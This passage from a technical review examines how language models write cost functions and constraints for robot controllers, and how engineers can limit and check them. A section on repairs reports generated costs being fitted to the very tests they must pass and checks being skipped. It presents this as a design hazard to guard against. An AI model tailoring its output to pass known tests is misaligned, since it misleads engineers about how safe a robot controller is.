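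Letting a language model write the formula also risks producing one that meets the prompt's requirements but is wrong at other positions. The study's prompt requires the formula to be at least zero at the lane's centre and at most zero at each edge, but sets no requirements elsewhere. One of the examples in the prompt, $\cos(\pi e/2e_{\max})$, meets these requirements but turns positive again between three and five times the limit. With a 3-metre limit, a car 12 metres from the centre would count as safe. Under one of the generated formulas, as printed, only the exact centre counts as safe. That is probably a misprint, since the paper reports normal driving, but the formula would pass a check at the three required points.

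A predictive safety filter doesn't need a barrier formula. It solves its own small MPC problem:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2,$$

subject to the prediction model, the fixed limits and a safe state at the end. The filter receives the controller's command and looks for a complete backup plan that starts as close to that command as possible. It sends the first action of this plan to the robot and saves the rest. If it can't find a plan in the next cycle, the robot follows the saved one. The feasible-set argument applies to this second problem, and the language model has no influence on its cost.

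The filter must solve this problem in every cycle, on top of the main controller's work. If both use the same prediction model or people tracker, one error can make both fail. The main controller also keeps minimizing the bad cost function, so the robot may drive up to the boundary and stay there, blocking a doorway. A sensible system would count how often the filter intervenes and discard a generated cost function that needs constant correction.

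### When the model writes some of the constraints

*NARRATE* (Ismail, Arbues and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot-arm system in which GPT-4 divides a request into steps and then, under a second prompt, writes a cost, equality constraints and inequality constraints for each step in CasADi. The engineers add their own constraints, which keep the gripper above the table and limit its speed. The controller plans for the gripper as if it were a single point that can move and rotate, and a faster controller follows the plan.

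In one example, the arm has to move above a blue cube without hitting a red one. The printed constraint keeps the gripper at least half a cube's width from the red cube's centre, which is only as far as the cube's face, so a gripper carrying another cube of the same size would hit it. The target in the printed cost function is also below the blue cube. This sign error is probably a misprint, because the direction is correct in another example. If the error did occur, the engineers' constraint would keep the gripper out of the table, but nothing would stop it from pressing on the blue cube.

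The team ran each of six tasks 50 times in simulation, with and without the generated constraints:

| Task | Success without | Success with | Failed by collision without | Failed by collision with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 50% | 92% | 48% | 2% |
| Arrange cubes in an L | 24% | 58% | 66% | 12% |
| Build a pyramid | 32% | 76% | 58% | 2% |
| Clean a pan | 64% | 62% | 10% | 4% |
| Move a wet sponge (two arms) | 64% | 68% | 18% | 16% |
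| Cook a steak (two arms) | 0% | 30% | 50% | 30% |

On average, success rose from 39 to 64 per cent, and failures by collision fell from 42 to 11 per cent. Successful single-arm runs took 23 seconds instead of 38. Constraints helped with more than avoiding obstacles. To carry a frying pan by its two handles, the grippers had to stay a constant distance apart, which the model expressed as an equality constraint. The arms never completed this task without constraints.

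The system succeeded in 32 of 40 trials on a real arm. Three of the ten stacking trials failed because of collisions, which the team attributes to position measurements that were off by up to about a centimetre.

These results are a good argument for letting a model propose constraints, but they aren't evidence that it can be trusted with protection. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that nothing verifies the constraints the model writes. A model that omits a bystander from the cost function could also omit the bystander from the constraints.

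A generated constraint can also disrupt the task. *NARRATE* moves to the next step when the cost is low enough, when it has almost stopped changing, or when time runs out. If a mistaken constraint stops the gripper short of its goal, the cost stops changing, so the system could move on and release a cube in the wrong place.

An earlier design lets the language model control much less. In *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 chooses the left, middle or right lane for a car on a simulated highway, and its choice becomes a hard constraint on the MPC. This also makes the optimization easier, because the solver no longer has to choose a lane while it plans the motion.

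If the MPC has no feasible plan for the chosen lane, the software reports this to the model, which chooses again. If the new choice also has no feasible plan, the car stays in its lane and brakes hard enough to avoid the car in front. This backup ignores any car behind. The team justifies this on the grounds that their car usually drives faster than the others.

The car completed five episodes, totalling 1,500 control steps, without a collision and averaged 34.3 m/s. A comparison system in which a language model made decisions under a simpler safety rule crashed in four of five episodes. Five episodes are too few to estimate a crash rate, and the language model is old, but combining a short list of choices, a feasibility test and a fixed backup is still useful.

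The language model has only three possible answers when choosing a lane, but its choice can also affect which vehicles the safety constraint protects. In the original problem, the car must keep its distance from vehicles in whatever lane it occupies. In the version with the language model, the constraint as printed covers only vehicles in the chosen lane, so it ignores those in the lane the car is still leaving.

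The language-guided safety certificate from the icy-road study lets the model loosen a limit directly. A user describes the desired ride, and the model chooses a permitted distance from the lane's centre of 3, 5 or 10 metres. It also chooses an initial estimate of the road's friction, the uncertainty of that estimate and the noise level of the friction measurements, which gives 36 combinations in total. In the prompt, larger lane limits are associated with more aggressive driving, and one of the test requests is to reduce the safety margin for faster results.

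The protection comes from an estimate of $\Psi$, the probability that the car will stay within the lane limit for a fixed time ahead. A constraint on the next command stops this probability from falling too quickly as it approaches a target, such as 90 per cent. The researchers prove that if the probability starts above the target, its expected value stays at or above the target. This guarantee applies to the average over many runs, so the car can still exceed the lane limit in an individual run.

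The experiments tested five language models on simulated icy roads and measured the share of time the car stayed within 3 metres of the lane's centre, regardless of the limit the model chose. The table gives the range across the five models. The other two controllers received parameters from the same models but did not use the certificate.

| Request | With the certificate | Adaptive MPC | MPC with a different barrier method |
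|---|---|---|---|
| Drive aggressively | 96–100% | 39–50% | 48–68% |
| Then drive conservatively | 96–100% | 54–60% | 61–72% |
| User wrongly says the road is dry | 94–100% | 23–78% | 19–59% |
| User repeats the error | 100% | 49–65% | 45–76% |

The certificate clearly made more difference than the choice of language model. The results provide less evidence about the effect of loosening the limit, because the car stayed about a metre from the centre on average even when users asked for aggressive driving. The tests therefore rarely showed how the car behaves near a 10-metre limit, which is well outside any normal lane.

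The certificate also holds only if the robot starts in a safe state. In a separate test, the researchers classed only 37 of 108 settings as feasible, because in the other 71 no method reached a 30 per cent probability of staying safe.

The language model edits the prediction model when it sets the initial friction estimate. When users wrongly described the road as dry, language models set this estimate between 0.82 and 0.90. Measurements later brought it down to about 0.35, close to the truth. The language model also affects how quickly the estimate falls, because it sets the standard deviation assumed for the measurements. Suppose the initial estimate is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and every measurement reads 0.35. If the language model sets the measurements' standard deviation to 0.05, the estimate falls below 0.45 after five measurements, which takes one second at five measurements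 per second. If it chooses 0.3, this takes 163 measurements, or over half a minute.

### Letting the model tighten limits but not loosen them

Letting the model add restrictions but never remove any keeps most of the benefit of model-written constraints. If the engineers allow speeds up to 1.0 m/s and the model requests a limit of 0.6 m/s, the controller uses 0.6 m/s. If the model requests 2.0 m/s, the controller still uses 1.0 m/s. For clearances, the controller uses the larger of the two values. If the model writes constraints as code, the software adds them to the fixed ones.

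The controller searches $\mathcal F\cap\mathcal M$, where $\mathcal F$ contains the plans that meet the engineers' limits and $\mathcal M$ contains those that meet the model's constraints. Any plan it finds therefore meets the engineers' limits, even if the model's constraints make no sense. *NARRATE* treats its table and speed constraints this way, but the small race car that Baumann and colleagues tested has ranges that let the model loosen constraints.

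The model's constraints can conflict with the fixed ones, leaving no plan that satisfies both. Suppose a delivery robot is moving at 1.0 m/s when the model lowers its speed limit to 0.3 m/s. If the robot can brake at no more than 2 m/s² and plans in steps of 0.1 seconds, it can only slow to 0.8 m/s in the next step, so it cannot meet the new limit in that step. The software should lower the limit no faster than the robot can brake, in this case to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and then 0.3 m/s.

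Clearances are harder to phase in because the robot doesn't control where people go. If the model raises the clearance from 0.5 to 1.5 metres while a patient is 1.2 metres away, even a stationary robot breaks the new constraint. In a narrow corridor, the robot may be unable to pass anyone. The controller could apply the larger clearance only while the robot is moving, or treat the extra metre as a soft constraint and keep the original 0.5 metres as a hard one.

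Some restrictions make a robot more dangerous. A minimum speed shrinks the feasible set, so a rule that permits any change that shrinks this set would allow it, even though the robot could no longer stop. Engineers should let the model restrict a quantity only if the robot can still stop safely at every setting.

When the intersection is empty, the software needs a backup that doesn't depend on the language model. The tighten-only rule makes this easier to provide. If every accepted plan ended in a safe stop under the engineers' limits, the rest of the last plan is still available. The software can drop the language model's constraints, replace its cost with a fixed braking cost, and stop the robot. In a different setting, Dey and Bhasin's similar controller updates its prediction model and safety margins as it learns, and returns to a backup problem if an update leaves no feasible plan.

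If the model could loosen limits, this backup might not work. A robot that had accelerated to 2 m/s under a looser limit would already be exceeding the original 1.0 m/s limit and might not have room to stop.

One drawback of the rule is that it would have rejected the reversing instruction that Baumann and colleagues tested, unless the engineers had allowed negative speeds in advance. It also doesn't stop someone from immobilizing the robot by setting the speed limit to zero.

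### What EU law requires

European Union law will restrict which settings a machine may change. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets safety requirements for the design of machinery and replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

Annex III of the regulation requires manufacturers to set the limits of a machine's safety functions as part of their risk assessment. It prohibits any change to a control system's settings or rules, by the machine or its operators, that could lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must also identify safety-critical software and data, protect them against accidental or intentional corruption, and make the machine collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration.

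The annex adds requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make such a machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must also record data about their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that this data is kept for a year.

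The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". It is unclear whether the term covers a robot whose language model rewrites the controller's cost function, because the robot's behaviour changes but the model itself may not. The general ban on hazardous changes to settings would apply either way. The ban doesn't forbid a language model from changing weights or targets, or require a tighten-only rule, but compliance would be much easier to argue if there were a fixed set of limits that the model could not change.

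The division between the model and the safety functions may also affect who has to assess the machine. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, independent assessment is compulsory for self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions. A model that adjusts only the smoothness of a ride, under fixed constraints, probably falls outside this category, but that is much harder to argue for a model that writes barrier functions.

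Many systems in the research literature fall outside the regulation, which excludes most road vehicles, machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, and many household appliances. It would presumably cover a commercial hospital delivery robot.

More detailed rules for AI are still to come. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to EUROGIP, moves machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly to products. It requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those used as safety components, to the machinery regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

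## Checking a generated cost before the robot uses it

Fixed constraints limit the damage from a bad cost function, but the robot may still spend its time operating at those limits. A pre-execution check is meant to keep such a function off the robot. Some checks take milliseconds and others take hours, so it makes sense to run the fastest first and stop at the first failure. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (2026) describes a system for checking code written by language models. The system checks syntax first, then undefined names, the required interface, imports, whether the code runs, and finally its behaviour.

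### Parsing and allowed symbols

The check that takes the least computation needs only the text of the function. A parser turns the text into a tree of operations without running it, and the software rejects any name or operation that isn't on a list of allowed ones. For the delivery robot, the list might include the robot's state, the positions of people, arithmetic and `if_else`, but not file access or network connections. A list of allowed symbols is safer than a list of banned ones because engineers can't think of every dangerous function in advance.

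The parser can also stop generated code from overwriting existing functions and values. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about training text models rather than robots, describes a sandbox that rejects any generated reward that would redefine one of three fixed reward functions. The robot's software could likewise reject code that assigns a new value to a person's position.

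Older models often failed even these simple tests. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), which presents the CARD system, reports that generated reward code for twelve simulated manipulation tasks failed to run 48 per cent of the time with one free-form method and 6 per cent with *Language to Rewards*, where the model only fills in a template. Many of the free-form failures came from undefined variables, which a parser can find.

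Software can also check that the code mentions what the user asked about. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a step that checks industrial robot programs for the objects, tools and signals that the user named. Such a check would catch a response to "keep away from patients" that never refers to people, but not one in which the cost term for people has the wrong sign.

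All later checks run the code, so they need an isolated process with a time limit. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) uses one for generated simulation scripts because models sometimes write infinite loops.

### Units, finite values and slopes

In a units check, engineers label each variable with its unit, and software works out the unit of every expression. The software rejects sums and comparisons whose units don't match, such as the printed *Hey Robot!* function's comparison of a squared distance with a plain distance. But a weight can take any unit, so the check can't show whether a whole term makes sense unless engineers label the weights too. It also can't distinguish the distance to a person from the distance to a wall, since both are in metres.

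Next, the software evaluates the function at many states, including extreme ones. A term $1/g^2$, where $g$ is the gap to the nearest person, fails this check because it is infinite when $g = 0$. The software should also call the function without the person's position and reject it if it returns an ordinary cost, because the code may be treating a missing position as an empty corridor.

For solvers that follow slopes, the software can compare the solver's own derivative with a numerical estimate:

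$$\frac{J(g+h)-J(g-h)}{2h}.$$

Suppose the cost jumps by 50 when a person comes within half a metre. With $h$ at one millimetre, the estimated derivative near the jump is 25,000, but the solver's derivative is zero. Only about one in 2,500 random samples over a range of five metres would land close enough to the jump to reveal this mismatch. A better check is to evaluate the function at every centimetre, which takes 501 evaluations and shows the jump as a large difference between neighbouring values.

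A smooth, finite cost function with correct units can still send the robot towards people, so the software also needs examples of good and bad behaviour to test it against.

### Ranking known good and bad cases

Suppose the delivery robot passes a person at a distance of 1.2 metres and a speed of 0.8 m/s in recording A. In recording B, it passes at 0.2 metres and 1.0 m/s. A sound cost must rank A as better. Take a cost with a target speed of 1.0 m/s, a person term of $1/(g^2+0.1)$ and weights of 1:

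| Version of the cost | Cost of A | Cost of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.69 | 7.14 | Pass |
| Person term has the wrong sign | −0.61 | −7.14 | Reject |
| Person term is missing | 0.04 | 0 | Reject |

This comparison catches two serious faults without running the solver. It would also reject a person weight below about 0.006, because B's higher speed would then count for more than the close pass. Engineers should choose only rankings that no legitimate request can reverse. For example, they should not rank a slow run against a fast one if both keep well clear of people, because a request to hurry may properly reverse that order.

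CARD uses a stricter form of this test for rewards. Written for costs, and leaving out a discount on later steps, it requires

$$\max_{\tau\in G}\bar J(\tau)\;<\;\min_{\tau\in B}\bar J(\tau),$$

where $G$ contains successful runs, $B$ contains failed ones, and $\bar J$ is the average cost per step. The worst successful run must beat the best failed run. The average matters because failed runs usually last longer, which would distort a total. In practice, the system accepts a reward if the proportion of correct rankings exceeds a threshold, apparently 80 per cent. That saves training time, but a robot that works near people should meet the strict version.

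Engineers may not have recordings of failures. *PROF* (2025) describes making substitutes by adding random noise to expert runs, then checking that the original runs score better than the noisy ones. But noise mostly produces clumsy behaviour, which isn't necessarily dangerous.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, test generated costs directly. Their method trains a policy from recordings that are almost all safe. A language model writes a function that labels each state as safe or unsafe, which is simpler than the graded cost that MPC minimizes. The software accepts the function only if it flags all 100 known unsafe samples and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe ones. The upper limit rules out a function that calls everything unsafe, while the lower limit forces some caution, because a state just outside a danger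 zone can lead into it.

In one published example, the robot must not come within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The model (o4-mini) needed three drafts:

| Draft | Distance at which it flags a hazard | Safe samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 2% (too lax) |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 40% (too strict) |
| 3 | 0.45 m | Accepted |

After each failed draft, the software gave the model the percentage and the permitted range. Across 17 simulated tasks, the average violation score of the trained policies fell from 1.45 with no feedback to 0.60 with up to ten rounds. Xue and colleagues count 1 or below as safe. The average task reward hardly changed. But the effect varied between tasks. On one task where a car pushes a box, the score was 1.19 with no feedback, 3.77 with up to five rounds and 0.04 with up to ten.

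This is good evidence that known examples can improve a generated cost, but it doesn't show how well the same check would work for MPC. An MPC solver searches for low-cost plans and may find a bad one that looks nothing like the recordings.

### A trial solve

A trial solve runs the real solver with the new cost from a set of recorded starting states. For the delivery robot, 200 states could include empty corridors, crowds and positions close to a wall. The software checks that the solver returns a feasible plan before its deadline each time. With a limit of 100 milliseconds per solve, the whole test takes at most 20 seconds. The test should run on the same type of computer as the robot's, since a faster machine could meet deadlines that the robot would miss.

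This check rejects costs that are too slow or too badly scaled for the solver. The software can also detect that a request had no effect by solving the same states with the old cost and comparing the commands. But the check can miss a reversed sign, because the solver can minimize that cost just as easily as the correct one. A single solve also covers only a few seconds of motion, so it can't show that the robot will circle forever.

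*Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about scripts for molecular simulations. Short trial runs reveal most of the obvious errors, but an expert still has to judge whether a script that runs is scientifically correct.

### Simulated runs

In a full simulation, the controller runs a whole task with the new cost, and the software compares the result with limits engineers set beforehand. The limits might cover collisions, clearance, arrival time and how often the safety filter intervenes. Simulation can expose problems that develop slowly or depend on how several parts of the controller work together.

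Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, simulate every change that a language model proposes for a production line that moves a thin film over motor-driven rollers. They test a whole controller with its new settings, not a cost function by itself. A change must meet three conditions:

- The motor commands and their rates of change stay within limits.
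- A combined score for tracking error, overshoot and settling time improves.
- The largest tracking error stays below a tolerance even when the line's physical parameters vary.

The combined score could improve even if the tracking error got much worse. As printed, the score is the square root of the sum of the squares of three values with different units. In simulation, the first controller had a tracking error of 0.38 newtons, an overshoot of 16.3 per cent and a settling time of 1.6 seconds, so overshoot accounts for nearly all of its score. If the software uses these units, doubling the tracking error while cutting the overshoot to 16.2 per cent would improve the score. A separate limit for each value would prevent this.

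In the experiments, a second simulation stood in for the real production line. The team deliberately made the checking simulation inaccurate, with a third less friction and disturbances a fifth as strong. The first controller's tracking error was 2.36 newtons in the second simulation, about six times its error in the checking simulation. Two approved changes reduced it to 1.04 newtons. In another test, where the film sped up, three approved changes reduced the error from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons.

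So even an inaccurate simulation can help select useful changes. But Li and colleagues don't report how many proposals their check rejected, or whether any of the rejected proposals would have caused harm. Their results show that the adjustments worked, but give little evidence of how much protection the check provided.

Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026), in *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, also test whole controllers. A language model writes a complete program that drives a small robot past fixed obstacles. The tests look for required functions and banned libraries, then check components such as the path planner, and finally drive the simulated robot. On a two-dimensional map, the robot must get within 20 pixels of its goal in 2,500 steps without a collision. If a program fails, a second model edits the code or adds instructions to the prompt, and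 the tests run again. The team ran this process five times for each writing model, with up to 20 rounds per run:

| Writing model | Runs that passed in the first round (of 5) | Share of all programs that passed | Round by which all five runs had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 14% | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 25% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 33% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 45% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 45% | 5 |

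Most programs failed, so testing them before use was worthwhile here. But the obstacles never moved, and the team didn't report trying the finished programs on a map not used during repair.

### What a series of clean runs shows

Suppose a cost has a probability $p$ of failing in each simulated run. The probability that it passes $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this equal to 5 per cent:

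$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, a clean series would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Runs without a failure | Exact bound | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.01% |

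*Hey Robot!* reports 60 simulated runs without a collision, which is consistent with a collision rate of up to about 5 per cent for that mix of instructions. Even 300 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 per cent, which is one failure every two and a half days if the delivery robot makes 40 trips a day.

The bound applies only if the robot meets situations like the simulated ones, in roughly the same proportions. If a person steps out of a doorway in one run out of a hundred, 300 runs include only about three such cases. Even if all three are clean, the bound for that situation is 63 per cent. Engineers should therefore simulate rare but dangerous situations separately, with hundreds of runs for each. The runs must also differ in ways that matter, because 300 runs in one corridor with tiny changes provide much less information than the formula assumes.

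Repeating a simulation doesn't correct errors in the simulator. Lu and colleagues suspect that wrong friction estimates caused most of the failures on their real arm. If so, more runs with the same estimates would have produced more simulated successes and the same failures on the arm. Varying the friction between runs would have been more useful.

### Formal verification

A proof can cover every state in a defined set, whereas simulation covers only a sample. For example, engineers might want to prove that the delivery robot's cost never falls as the robot gets closer to a person. If only the person term depends on the gap $g$, its slope is

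$$\frac{d}{dg}\left(\frac{w_p}{g^2+0.1}\right)=-\frac{2w_p\,g}{(g^2+0.1)^2}\le 0\qquad\text{for } g\ge0,\; w_p\ge0.$$

The cost therefore never rises as the gap grows. If the sign were reversed, the slope would be positive and the proof would fail. Algebra software can handle simple formulas like this one, but long programs and contact between objects are much harder to handle. The proof covers only the stated property, so it doesn't show that the weight is large enough to keep the robot away from people.

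*HELIOS* (2026) uses algebra software to check a language model's derivations for spacecraft trajectories. In some cases, it skips the check and relies on the model's derivation. A robot's software should not treat a skipped check as a successful one.

In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the problem specification and formal software builds the controller. The language model translates a description into the limits of the area, the starting point, the targets and the obstacles. The software divides the area into small cells and works out every cell the vehicle could enter after each command. It then finds commands that reach the target without entering an obstacle. If the software's model of the vehicle is sound, the controller is correct for that specification.

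The proof doesn't cover the translation. If the model records an obstacle's edge at 6 metres instead of 6.5, the software will guarantee a safe route around the wrong obstacle. Bayat and colleagues therefore use a second language-model agent to compare the specification with the original description. They tested 60 instructions, made from three paraphrases of each of 20 problems:

| Method | Correct (of 60) |
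|---|---|
| The model plans the route itself | 7 |
| The model writes the specification for formal software | 34 |
| A second agent also checks the specification | 39 |

This experiment tests problem specifications rather than costs. The largest gain came from using formal software to plan the route. The checking agent added only five correct answers, but it also blocked all but a few of the remaining wrong ones, which matters more for safety.

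### Approval by a person

A person can reject an objective that passes every automatic test but isn't what they wanted. In the 2026 driving system by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, the user confirms a plain-language description before new weights take effect. This check depends on the description matching the code, and a model may describe what it intended to write rather than what it wrote. *RF-Agent* (2026) addresses a similar problem by having the model describe a finished reward function again from the code.

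Engineers could show a nurse the results of the simulations instead of the weights, since even an accurate description of the weights won't help much. A result might be "arrives 40 seconds sooner and passes people at 0.6 metres instead of 0.9". A nurse can judge whether that is acceptable, but can't be expected to notice a missing test or a rare failure. People who approve dozens of harmless changes a day may stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask only about changes that noticeably affect the robot's behaviour.

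### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

Suppose a language model makes an error in 20 per cent of its cost functions, and a second model that checks them misses 20 per cent of the errors. If the two models' mistakes are independent, 4 per cent of the functions contain an undetected error. If half of the errors instead come from a misinterpretation that both models share, the checker misses all of those and 20 per cent of the rest, so 12 per cent of the functions contain an undetected error.

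When a language model writes both the cost and its tests, the same error is especially likely to appear in both. For example, both may require a gap of 0.5 metres to a person but measure it from the robot's centre instead of its edge. A robot with a radius of 0.3 metres would then pass the test while leaving a real gap of only 0.2 metres.

In *RF-Agent*, a language model predicts how an expert would complete the task, then scores the generated reward by how well it matches that prediction. If the model misinterprets the task, the reward and the prediction may both be wrong in the same way. The system uses this score only to help choose promising candidates, and the score's influence decreases as the search continues. In Bayat and colleagues' system, the writer and the checker are both GPT-4o with different prompts, so they may also misinterpret the task in the same way.

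Simulation can miss a failure when it relies on the same estimates as the controller. Lu and colleagues used a vision-language model's friction estimates in both the controller's predictions and the simulations that tested the cost programs. With a 3D-printed cup, the controller predicted a firm grip, but the cup slipped on the real arm.

Tests from engineers, recordings of real accidents and measured friction values are more independent. A second language model can still be useful if it can only reject. *PYTHALAB-MERA* applies this rule to an optional model-based judge, which may veto code that passed the ordinary tests but can't approve code that failed them. An unreliable judge may therefore block good code, but it doesn't let through more bad code than the tests alone would.

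### Repairs that fit the tests

Sending test results back to the model usually helps, but each new attempt is another chance for a poor cost to pass by luck. Suppose a cost fails in 10 per cent of situations and must succeed in all 20 test runs to pass. It passes with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. If the model writes ten equally poor costs, the chance that at least one passes is about 73 per cent.

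The $3/n$ bound is therefore too low after several attempts. If the software allows up to ten candidates and tests each on $n$ fresh runs, engineers can divide the 5 per cent by ten, which raises the bound to about $5.3/n$. Reusing the same runs for every repair is worse, because the model can adapt to those particular cases.

In some published systems, the model could fit its output to the tests it has to pass. In one of Xue and colleagues' examples, the model had to flag all 100 known cases of a walking robot moving too fast. Its first draft used a safety margin of 5 per cent and caught 98. A margin of 10 per cent caught 99, and 15 per cent caught them all. The larger margin is sensible, but a perfect score on the cases used to choose it is weaker evidence than one on new cases. In Tripathi and colleagues' system, the prompt gives the writing model the main pass criteria. The repair process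 also adds detailed rules after failures, such as turning for 40 steps if the robot makes no progress for 25. Such a rule may work well in general or may only suit one map.

Longer repair loops can make the result worse. Bayat and colleagues allow only two rounds because, in longer loops, the writing agent sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid to the checker. In tests of CARD, performance on two of nine tasks fell considerably after a third round of changes. The best protection is to test the cost on a final set of scenarios that the model never sees. If the cost fails, the software shouldn't send the model the details and then reuse the same set.

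### Delay and what to do after a rejection

Checking can take much longer than writing the cost. *Verify2Act* (2026) describes a system that checks plans rather than costs, and reports that each planning call takes about 24 seconds with checks and 3.4 seconds without. Xue and colleagues needed up to 12 minutes for ten rounds of writing and checking. If the delivery robot's simulator runs 100 times faster than real time, 300 one-minute trips take three minutes on one processor, and 30,000 trips take five hours.

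A hospital could run the longest tests overnight and store the costs that pass. For a new request, the robot can continue with its current cost while the checks run in the background. People will have moved by the time the checks finish, so the software should do one more trial solve from the robot's current position before switching. Urgent requests such as "stop" or "slow down" should skip this process and use settings that engineers have already tested.

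The simplest rule is not to use a cost that fails the check, but several systems make exceptions. Xue and colleagues' software uses the best failing candidate after ten queries. Lu and colleagues run the latest program on the real arm even if it never succeeded within the allowed number of simulations. With a less accurate prediction model, the system in *Verify2Act* couldn't verify 38 per cent of its plans in time and carried them out anyway. The unverified plans succeeded 67 per cent of the time and the verified ones 59 per cent, so in that version the check provided almost no useful information. Such exceptions may be reasonable in a laboratory, but on a hospital robot they would defeat the purpose of checking.

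Bayat and colleagues' system stops after the second failure and reports the problem to the user. Li and colleagues' system keeps the current controller running while the model revises a rejected change, and it alerts the maintenance team if an adjustment doesn't restore normal performance.

After a rejection, the delivery robot could combine these approaches by keeping its last accepted cost, letting the model try once more, and then telling the nurse which part of the request it couldn't carry out. If the nurse wanted to undo that last accepted cost, the robot should instead switch to a slow, tested default or stop somewhere that doesn't block the corridor.

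## Harmful requests that satisfy every limit

Suppose someone tells the delivery robot to wait by the doors at the end of the corridor, and the doors are a fire exit. The cost needs only two terms:

$$J=w_p\lVert p-p_{\text{door}}\rVert^2+w_v v^2,$$

where $p$ is the robot's position and $v$ its speed. The signs are right, the weights are ordinary, and the solver has no trouble with the function. The robot drives to the doors below 1.0 m/s, keeps clear of everyone on the way and stops. This plan was in the feasible set all along. Standing still clear of obstacles is even the backup action that a designer might choose for this robot.

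The US workplace rule in eCFR's *Maintenance, safeguards, and operational features for exit routes* forbids placing equipment in an exit route, even temporarily. Robots have already caused trouble just by standing in the wrong place. The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) reports that a wheelchair user said a delivery robot had trapped her in the road by waiting in the curb ramp. In a milder case, ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes several robots that rerouted at once and bunched up on the sidewalk. This kind of harm can happen without a language model, and neither article mentions one.

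A user could also ask the robot to follow one particular person all day. With a cost function like the one in *Hey Robot!*, the robot could do this without a collision. But the person may not want to be followed, and other patients may be waiting for their medicine.

Harmful requests can satisfy every limit for three reasons. The engineers may not have encoded the condition that makes the result harmful. A fixed limit may allow a value that is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Or the person asking may have no right to make the request.

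### Conditions that nobody encoded

The delivery robot's constraints cover speed, motor commands, people and walls. They don't distinguish a fire exit from any other doorway or measure how long the robot has followed someone. At ten plans a second, the robot makes 288,000 plans in eight hours of following. Each plan covers a few seconds and is harmless by itself, so no constraint on a single plan can detect the problem, but a timer outside the controller could.

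*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a collision-only filter misses in simulations of a warehouse, a hospital and a residential street. In the unsafe tasks, the robot's ordinary controller directed it to do something like cross a line of traffic cones or drive too close to a forklift. The collision filter stopped none of the 30 unsafe runs. When a language model wrote general safety rules before the robot saw the site, the filter stopped 5 of the 30.

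An engineer can mark fire exits on a map in an afternoon, but there will always be another condition to add, and some conditions depend on combinations. *SafeMind* (2025), a set of tests for robot planners, includes a request to turn on a microwave with a cat inside. Turning on a microwave is almost always fine, so nobody would think to ban it.

### The same command in two situations

The clearest analysis of how the right answer changes with the situation is *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026), which studies language models that decide whether to allow typed commands to an industrial controller. One command is "Set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine has a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anyone reaching in. If the beams are clear and all other conditions are met, the model should allow the command. If something is blocking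 a beam, the machine must stay at zero speed, so the model should deny the command.

A checker that receives only the text can't get both cases right. Let $c$ be the command, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two machine states, and let $\sigma(c,s)$ be the correct answer. Suppose

$$\sigma(c,s_1)\neq\sigma(c,s_2).$$

The checker computes some function $f(c)$. Since $c$ is the same in both cases, the checker gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. Randomizing the answer doesn't help. If the checker gives the right answer for $s_1$ with probability $q$, it gives the right answer for $s_2$ with probability $1-q$, so the expected number of correct answers is $q+(1-q)=1$ out of two for any $q$. A more capable model doesn't change this, because its input doesn't distinguish $s_1$ from $s_2$.

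Taukoor and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair used one command in two states that required opposite answers, and a model scored only if it got both right. The four models were small ones that anyone can download:

| Model | Command only | Command and rules | Command, rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
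| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

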